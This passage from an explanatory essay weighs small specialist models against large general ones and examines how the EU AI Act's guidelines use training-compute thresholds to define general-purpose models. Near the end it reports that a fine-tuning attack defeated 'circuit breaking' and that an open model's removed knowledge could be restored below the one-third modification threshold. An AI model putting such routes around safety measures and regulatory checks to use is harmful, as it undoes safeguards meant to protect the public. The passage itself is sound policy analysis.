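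NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the subject. Two of the model families the paper cites as evidence are NVIDIA's own, and the paper recommends the company's software for running models. But NVIDIA also sells chips for large models, so it doesn't benefit only from small ones, and the paper describes its views as those of its authors. Some of the paper's comparisons favor small models because they use older large models as the standard, in one case models from two years earlier.

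The paper acknowledges the opposing view that a large model will outperform a small one of the same generation, even on a single task, because broad knowledge helps it understand unusual requests. Each specialist also costs money to build and maintain. If a request costs 1 cent with a general model and 0.05 cents with a specialist, a specialist that costs $5,000 to build pays for itself after about 526,000 requests. A company with a hundred rarely used tasks might therefore do better with one general model.

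A common compromise is to use small models by default and send hard cases to a large one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends this approach. If a fifth of the requests in the example also need the large model, the average cost rises to 0.25 cents, and the saving falls from twentyfold to fourfold. The system as a whole is no narrower, however, because it can still do everything the large model can.

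### How European law defines generality

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or what counts as a distinct task. The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 to provide legal certainty, according to its notice, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

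The guidelines use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a rough test:

| Compute | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP in training, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video | The model counts as general-purpose |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training | The model may count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| More than a third of the original model's training compute, used to modify it | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the modified model |

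PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission supported the lowest threshold with eight examples, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions, the law firm Orrick expected the guidelines to change as the technology develops.

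Compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it without testing the model. But it measures only the amount of training, and the variety of training matters more for transfer to new tasks. The guidelines partly account for this. According to PYMNTS, a payments and technology news outlet, they do not treat a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if its training compute passes the threshold.

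Broad models can also fall below the threshold. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold. Yet the team could test them on 53 subjects outside biology, from law to philosophy. The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still classify such a model by its abilities.

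The one-third rule is an even less reliable guide to changes in ability. A third of the compute used to train one of these models would be enough to fine-tune it on about 183 billion tokens. The attack that defeated circuit breaking used at most 305 million tokens, about a six-hundredth as many. Someone could therefore restore an open model's knowledge of a removed subject without coming close to the threshold.

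A test applied to one model at a time also fails to measure the breadth of a system made from many models. In a collection of services like Drexler's, every model might perform only one task and fall outside the definition, even though the collection could perform as many tasks as a general-purpose model.
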